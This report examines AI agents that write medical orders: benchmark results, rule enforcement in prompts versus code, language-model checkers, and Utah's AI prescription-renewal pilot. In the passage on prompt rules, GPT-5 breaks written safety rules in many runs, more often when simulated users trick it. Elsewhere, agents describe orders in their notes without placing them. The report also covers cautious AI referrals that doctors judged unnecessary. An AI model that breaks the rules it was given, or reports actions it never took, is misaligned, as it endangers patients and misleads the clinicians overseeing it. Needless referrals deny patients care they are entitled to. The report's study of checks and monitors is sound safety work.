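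Runs of the same task can also get the same score while differing greatly. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 50 MedAgentBench tasks that can involve adding to the patient record, five times each with identical inputs. At a common setting for randomness, Llama-3.1-8B wrote at least one order or record entry in 43 tasks, and these varied between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks, it wrote something on some runs and nothing on others. In 28, the code, dose or other clinical content changed. The benchmark gave every run the same failing mark in 22 of the 43 tasks. With almost no randomness, the clinical content never changed, but other parts of the orders still did in 11 of 21 tasks. These models passed less than a third of the tasks, so the rates don't apply to stronger models. The result shows why a test should compare the orders as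 well as the marks.

PhysicianBench is much harder and more realistic. Its 100 tasks come from cases in which a family doctor asked a specialist for advice, and each takes about 27 tool calls. The simulated record system carries out the orders, and the graders check what it then contains. Liu and colleagues tested 12 models:

| Model | Tasks completed | Prescribing tasks completed | Completed in all three runs |
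|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 41.0% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 28.2% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 26.9% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 14.1% | 6% |

The newest of these models date from April 2026, so current ones may do better. An agent completes a task only if it passes every step, so even a missing follow-up plan can fail the task. Averaged across models, about half of the failed steps involved clinical reasoning and 19% involved carrying out an action. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 seldom reached a plainly wrong conclusion. More often they left out a detail such as a dose or a safety warning, or described an order in their notes without placing it. An order checker reviews only orders that were placed, so another program would have to compare the notes with the orders to find missing ones.

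In one of the cases with a wrong conclusion, a 69-year-old woman's adrenal glands produced too little cortisol because of her long use of other drugs. Claude Opus 4.6 mistook this for a disease of the glands themselves and recommended fludrocortisone. She didn't need the drug, and it can raise blood pressure, which was a risk because she already had high blood pressure. Dose limits would not catch a normal dose of fludrocortisone. A table matching drugs to diagnoses might not catch the error either, because her record listed only "adrenal insufficiency, unspecified".

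### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

The simplest way to limit an agent is to write the rules in its prompt. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tested this on MedAgentBench. They used language models to write 88 safety rules and put all of them in GPT-5's prompt. In one version they also enforced 23 of the rules in code, so the tools rejected any call that broke one.

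| Version | Runs that broke an enforceable rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, agent writes its own web requests | 39% | 64% |
| Prompt only, eight specific tools | 23% | 59% |
| Prompt and code, the same eight tools | 0% | 67% |

The code rejects every action that would count as a violation, so the result of zero violations follows from the design. Without the code, GPT-5 broke explicit written rules in up to two-fifths of runs. Blocking those actions didn't reduce the number of tasks it completed. Hong and colleagues think this is because the tools explained each rejection, so the agent could correct its action and try again. When simulated users tried to trick the agent into breaking a rule, violations without the code rose to 78% and 62%.

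Hong and colleagues did not test dose limits. They left out ten rules that would have needed a medical expert, including the appropriate units for each drug. The closest comparison for doses is with the SepsisAgent experiments, in which guideline text in the prompt reduced overdosing but did not eliminate it.

Rules in code can also be too strict. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a program that automatically translated the same 88 rules into code and covered more of them than Hong's 23. On ordinary tasks, this code blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Some of these runs may have broken a rule, but a hospital couldn't use an ordering system that blocks nearly every order. The researchers measured how many rules the code enforced, but not whether the agent could still do its work.

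A program can block the most dangerous requests before the model sees them. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic assistant for clinics with few resources, in which code screens the clinician's question and refuses requests such as a child's drug dose. The screen made no mistakes on 21 test questions, but a screen with a true error rate of one in ten would achieve the same result about 11% of the time.

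Another option is a second language model that reviews the agent's actions. Ghafouri planted 416 errors in correct MedAgentBench runs, then compared a rule-based checker with six language-model judges that could see the patient's data. The table shows the share each caught for some of these errors.

| Planted error | Rule-based checker | Language-model judges, average |
|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100% | 93% |
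| Laboratory check skipped before an order | 100% | 95% |
| Right number, wrong unit | 30% | 99% |
| Valid code for the wrong drug, test or referral | 0% | 95% |
| Patient's result misreported | 70% | 49% |

The checker caught every dose error and every skipped test, but it missed every order that used a valid code for the wrong item. A table of permitted units for each drug would have caught many of the unit errors. Wrong codes are harder to catch because the checker would need information about what the order was for. Combining the checker with a majority vote of the judges caught 97% of the planted errors. One judge, the medically trained MedGemma, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses.

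The judges also raise false alarms. If 1% of an agent's runs contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct, and staff might override them as they do other alerts. A rule with an exact dose limit avoids this problem as long as the limit suits the patient.

Combining fixed rules with a language-model checker also worked best in radiology tests. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) reports serious errors in 19.4% of runs when restricted permissions were the agents' only safeguard, 16.7% when fixed rules were added and 13.2% when the checker was added too. The improvement from adding rules alone could have been due to chance. These agents weren't prescribing drugs, and the rules evidently didn't cover most of their serious errors.

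### Tapers, titration and conditional orders

Some doctors would object that a strict format can't express real prescriptions. A patient may need to taper a steroid over months. Nurses adjust the rate of norepinephrine every few minutes to keep blood pressure on target. Other orders depend on an event, such as a test result.

FHIR can express stop instructions, stepped courses and dose limits. The *Implementation guide for interoperable medicines*, a UK guide, includes a coded dose of 10 mg once a day for one day, followed by a coded "then stop". HL7's July 2026 draft can describe a course in steps, each with its own dose and duration, and can end a step when an event occurs. It can also set limits per dose, per period and per lifetime. One example is a chemotherapy course of epirubicin with a lifetime maximum of 900 mg per square metre of body surface. The six planned cycles add up to 540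 mg per square metre, so a patient who had already received 400 elsewhere would exceed the maximum, but a system could detect this only if someone had recorded the earlier treatment.

The harder problem is filling in the fields correctly. HL7's draft includes a prednisolone taper that starts at 60 mg each morning until three urine tests are negative, then drops to 50, 40 and 30 mg for a week each, and eventually to 10 mg. The coded versions leave out the 50 mg week and stop at 30 mg. One of them also puts the 40 mg and 30 mg doses in the same step. Elsewhere in the draft, doses in the same step apply over the same days, so a program could read this as 70 mg each morning, more than the starting dose. These are only illustrations in an unfinished standard, but they show that even its editors can make such mistakes, and an agent could make them too when writing orders for patients.

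Another of the examples contains two errors that a checker could help catch. The order sets a weekly maximum of 150 mg of methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders. But the regular doses total 145 mg a week, and the patient may take an extra 5 mg on up to two evenings, which brings the total to 155 mg. The coded version also turns "twice a week" into a limit of two tablets at a time, or 20 mg. Adding up the doses would expose the first error, and turning the codes back into plain words would make the second easy to spot.

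The doses of a titrated drug aren't known in advance, but the checker can check their bounds. An order for norepinephrine could specify a starting rate, the largest permitted change, a maximum rate and a target blood pressure. The checker approves those numbers, and a gate at the pump applies them to each change. The prednisolone order needs a different bound because its first step has no end date. If the urine tests never turn negative, the patient stays on 60 mg indefinitely. The checker could require a date by which a doctor must review the treatment.

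An agent could also avoid complicated orders by reading the latest test result each week and prescribing only the next week's dose. The checker would then check every dose against current data. However, if the agent failed in the middle of a long steroid course, the patient could run out of the drug, and stopping it suddenly can be dangerous. Writing the complete taper at the start avoids that risk.

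Some instructions will still not fit the structured fields. HL7 notes that "and holidays" in the methylphenidate order is ambiguous, and that its event codes are mainly for display and coordination, not for general calculation. An agent could put such instructions in a free-text field, but an order written only as free text would bypass the dose checks, much as basic mode does on an infusion pump. The checker should refer free-text-only orders to a pharmacist.

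## Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah has given an AI system a much narrower task than those of the order-writing agents in the previous section. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic, an online health company, renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The system's safety depends on a list of permitted drugs and on checks that the old prescription is still suitable. It doesn't use a patient simulator or predict a drug's effects on a patient.

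The pilot's rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The agreement runs for 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more, but the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the office may grant up to two. It also says that continuing past October 2026 requires a new decision, but not whether the office has made that decision. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after the launch, with a doctor reviewing every renewal.

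### What the system may renew

| Part of the order | What the agreement allows |
|---|---|
| Drug | One of 192 listed drugs or combinations, if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it |
| Dose and frequency | The same as in the existing prescription |
| Supply | 30, 60 or 90 days |
| Number of renewals | A limit for each drug, after which the patient must see a clinician in person or by video |
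| Patient | A Utah resident with a verified identity |

The system can renew an eligible prescription for one of the three periods or refer the request to a doctor. It can't start a drug or change a dose. The list of eligible drugs excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. Fortune (2026) reports that it also excludes drugs for pain management, but the list includes the painkillers ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and a headache remedy containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence.

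The list gives each drug's name, class and usual diagnoses, but no strength, route or maximum duration. These omissions matter for drugs such as ketorolac, a strong anti-inflammatory painkiller. US labels limit ketorolac tablets to five days because of the risk of bleeding and kidney damage, but the shortest renewal is 30 days. Under the agreement, the number of renewals will follow the standard of care for each drug. This should rule out ketorolac tablets, but the agreement doesn't state the limit for each drug. If the list also specified the form and longest permitted course, it would block this renewal without relying on a later check.

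The agreement sets out three phases of review. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. From then on, they check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

The office later changed the first step so that each group of drugs advances separately, with the office's approval, after doctors review 250 prescriptions in that group. If the groups are the nine classes in the list, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches phase two. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, 250 renewals of mostly blood-pressure and allergy drugs could have ended advance review for blood thinners too. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate of dangerous renewals could be as high as about 1.2%.

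### One renewal and one referral

Suppose a 58-year-old man takes 20 mg of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure and has no refills left. He proves his identity online and uploads a photo of his pill bottle. The system matches the name on the label to his identity and reads the drug and dose. If it can't do this, it tells him it can't help and gives him an address for technical support.

The system next checks Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records, and finds the same dose and no newer prescription. It asks him why he takes lisinopril and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, new illnesses, other medicines and recent laboratory tests. According to Doctronic's *Prescription refills*, the system screens for interactions, allergies and contraindications with First Data Bank, a commercial drug database. It finds no problems, so it recommends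 another 90 days at 20 mg. In phase one, a doctor must approve this before the order goes to the pharmacy. The pharmacist can see that an AI generated the renewal and can refer it back to a Doctronic doctor.

Suppose an 81-year-old woman asks for apixaban, a blood thinner. Her bottle is labeled 5 mg twice a day, but Surescripts shows a newer prescription for 2.5 mg, which her doctor wrote after her kidney function declined. The agreement requires the system to refer any such mismatch to a doctor, so it can't renew either dose.

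This check works because the dose change produced a new prescription. If her doctor had told her to stop apixaban after a stomach bleed, there might be no newer record, and the old prescription could still look active. The system would then depend on her mentioning the bleed or the instruction to stop.

### Risks that remain

Limiting the system to renewing drugs on a short list removes some of the dangers that an order checker has to look for. The system can't renew an opioid or choose the wrong drug for a new illness. It has to copy the existing dose, so it can't introduce a tenfold overdose, but it would repeat a dose that was wrong from the start.

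A drug can become unsafe while the prescription stays the same. Lisinopril can seriously harm a fetus, so a woman who becomes pregnant should stop taking it. Metformin may need a lower dose as kidney function declines, and patients with severe kidney disease shouldn't take it at all. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that pharmacy records don't reliably show pregnancy, new diagnoses, laboratory results or reactions to a drug. It also acknowledges that these gaps matter most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

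The list also doesn't limit combinations. Apixaban and ibuprofen are both on it, and taking them together raises the risk of bleeding. The interaction check can catch this if its input includes both drugs, but people often buy ibuprofen without a prescription, so it may not appear in pharmacy records. Some facts aren't in any record until someone measures them. Unlike a pharmacist, the AI can't take the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril (Drug Topics, 2026).

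The office considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record or, if that wasn't possible, a free video visit. It recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these and record the reason when a patient declines. One reason was access to care, since an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider. Another was that ordinary renewals are often approved with little information. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill using only the pharmacy's own records, and busy clinics approve many requests after a brief review.

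The list includes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Doctors routinely check kidney function for metformin, thyroid hormone for levothyroxine and potassium for spironolactone. This makes another of the memo's reasons weaker, namely that full records would add little because the list already leaves out such drugs.

The memo itself goes on to propose laboratory checks for some of the listed drugs:

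| Drug | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Questions about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before each refill; current laboratory results; a doctor's visit at about 90 days and reviews twice a year after that |
| Prednisone and similar steroids | No automatic renewal of short tapers; for long-term prednisone, a visit at 60 days and then every three months |
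| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at 90 days |

These rules add conditions for each drug to a yes-or-no list, which is a better way to define the action space. They still have gaps. For example, the memo doesn't name ticagrelor, a drug on the list that also prevents clots and can cause serious bleeding.

### Results from the first five months

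The state published the first results in May 2026. They come from Doctronic's own doctors. Applied to 100 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

| AI decision | Doctor's view | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Refer to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
| Refer to a doctor | Thought the referral too cautious | 9 |

Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, which raised the share of renewals supported by at least one doctor to 97%. The higher figure is biased in the system's favor because the second review could only turn a disagreement into an agreement. Nobody reports a second review of the cases the first doctor approved.

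A more basic limitation of both figures is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach bleed, the AI and the doctor could agree on a dangerous renewal. Reviewers would need the patient's full record or a follow-up call to find such errors.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. The agreement uses how often the AI and doctors agree as a benchmark but sets no minimum. The state requires at least 95% for newer pilots in which AI starts treatments, so the 91% would fall short. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, the state says that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, and that an independent evaluation has begun.

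About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and its doctors as posing between no risk and minor-to-moderate risk. The public had sent customer-support queries but none about safety. Outside security testing found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

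According to Fortune, Doctronic has also promoted a much higher figure, stating that its AI matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. The agreement shows that this number comes from a study of treatment plans in 500 urgent-care video visits, so it is weak evidence of how well the AI judges whether someone should stay on a blood thinner.

### The dispute over doctors' review

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that every refill requires a new clinical decision, and complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that when he sees patients after six months, their histories have often changed. He singled out the blood thinners on the list, which become dangerous if a patient develops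 a bleeding ulcer.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was checking every renewal. That is a good answer for phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases. The American College of Physicians recognises that doctors currently review the renewals, but objects to letting an AI approve them without a doctor's review at the time.

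Doctronic justifies the pilot by pointing to the harm from missed medicines. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their drugs causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. Running out of a blood-pressure drug because no appointment is available is dangerous. But the pilot has not yet shown that its patients take their medicines more reliably, so nobody can weigh that benefit against the errors.

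The company and the state also view the cautious referrals differently. Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. In a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The figures support the state's view. Doctors considered 19 of every 28 referrals justified, so a lower threshold for approval could let some of those requests through along with the nine referred unnecessarily.

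### The law on AI prescribing

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) explains that state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's agreement with Doctronic waives only the state's restrictions. The state licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company follows the agreement, and relaxes some telehealth rules. Federal law still applies, and patients can still sue.

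Each renewal goes out under a licensed doctor's name, and according to the state's FAQ, that doctor remains responsible. But the agreement protects doctors from state discipline if their only role is as the named prescriber and they have no direct contact with the patient. So once advance review ends, a prescription may carry the name of a doctor who never looked at it and whom the licensing division has agreed not to discipline for that.

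A patient's right to sue depends partly on the company's terms. According to the state's memo, Doctronic's terms said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memo proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The FAQ now says that companies in these pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law professor, considers most of the listed drugs low risk, but notes in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled who is liable when such a system harms someone.

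The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The agency's January 2026 guidance on decision-support software explains an exemption from its medical device rules for software that advises a health professional who can independently check the basis for the advice. Phase one arguably qualifies, but a system that sends renewals to a pharmacy without prior review doesn't seem to. The FDA's rules for closed-loop devices such as insulin controllers weren't written for such a system either.

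The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in the US House in January 2025, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved or cleared it. The bill went to committee and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. A broader Senate bill, the SANDBOX Act, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

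### From renewals to new prescriptions

Utah has extended the idea to other companies. Legion Health renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, and in October 2026 the state added three more pilots, covering prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The lists of permitted drugs in the renewal pilots range from about 20 to about 200 drugs.

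The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than renewals because the AI may diagnose a patient and start a treatment. Its action space limits treatment to low-risk drugs applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and excludes all acne drugs taken by mouth. The system must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Since there is no earlier prescription to copy, two doctors must independently approve each order in the first stage. Mello had warned that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use. The acne pilot came nine months after the state announced a programme that ruled out new prescriptions.
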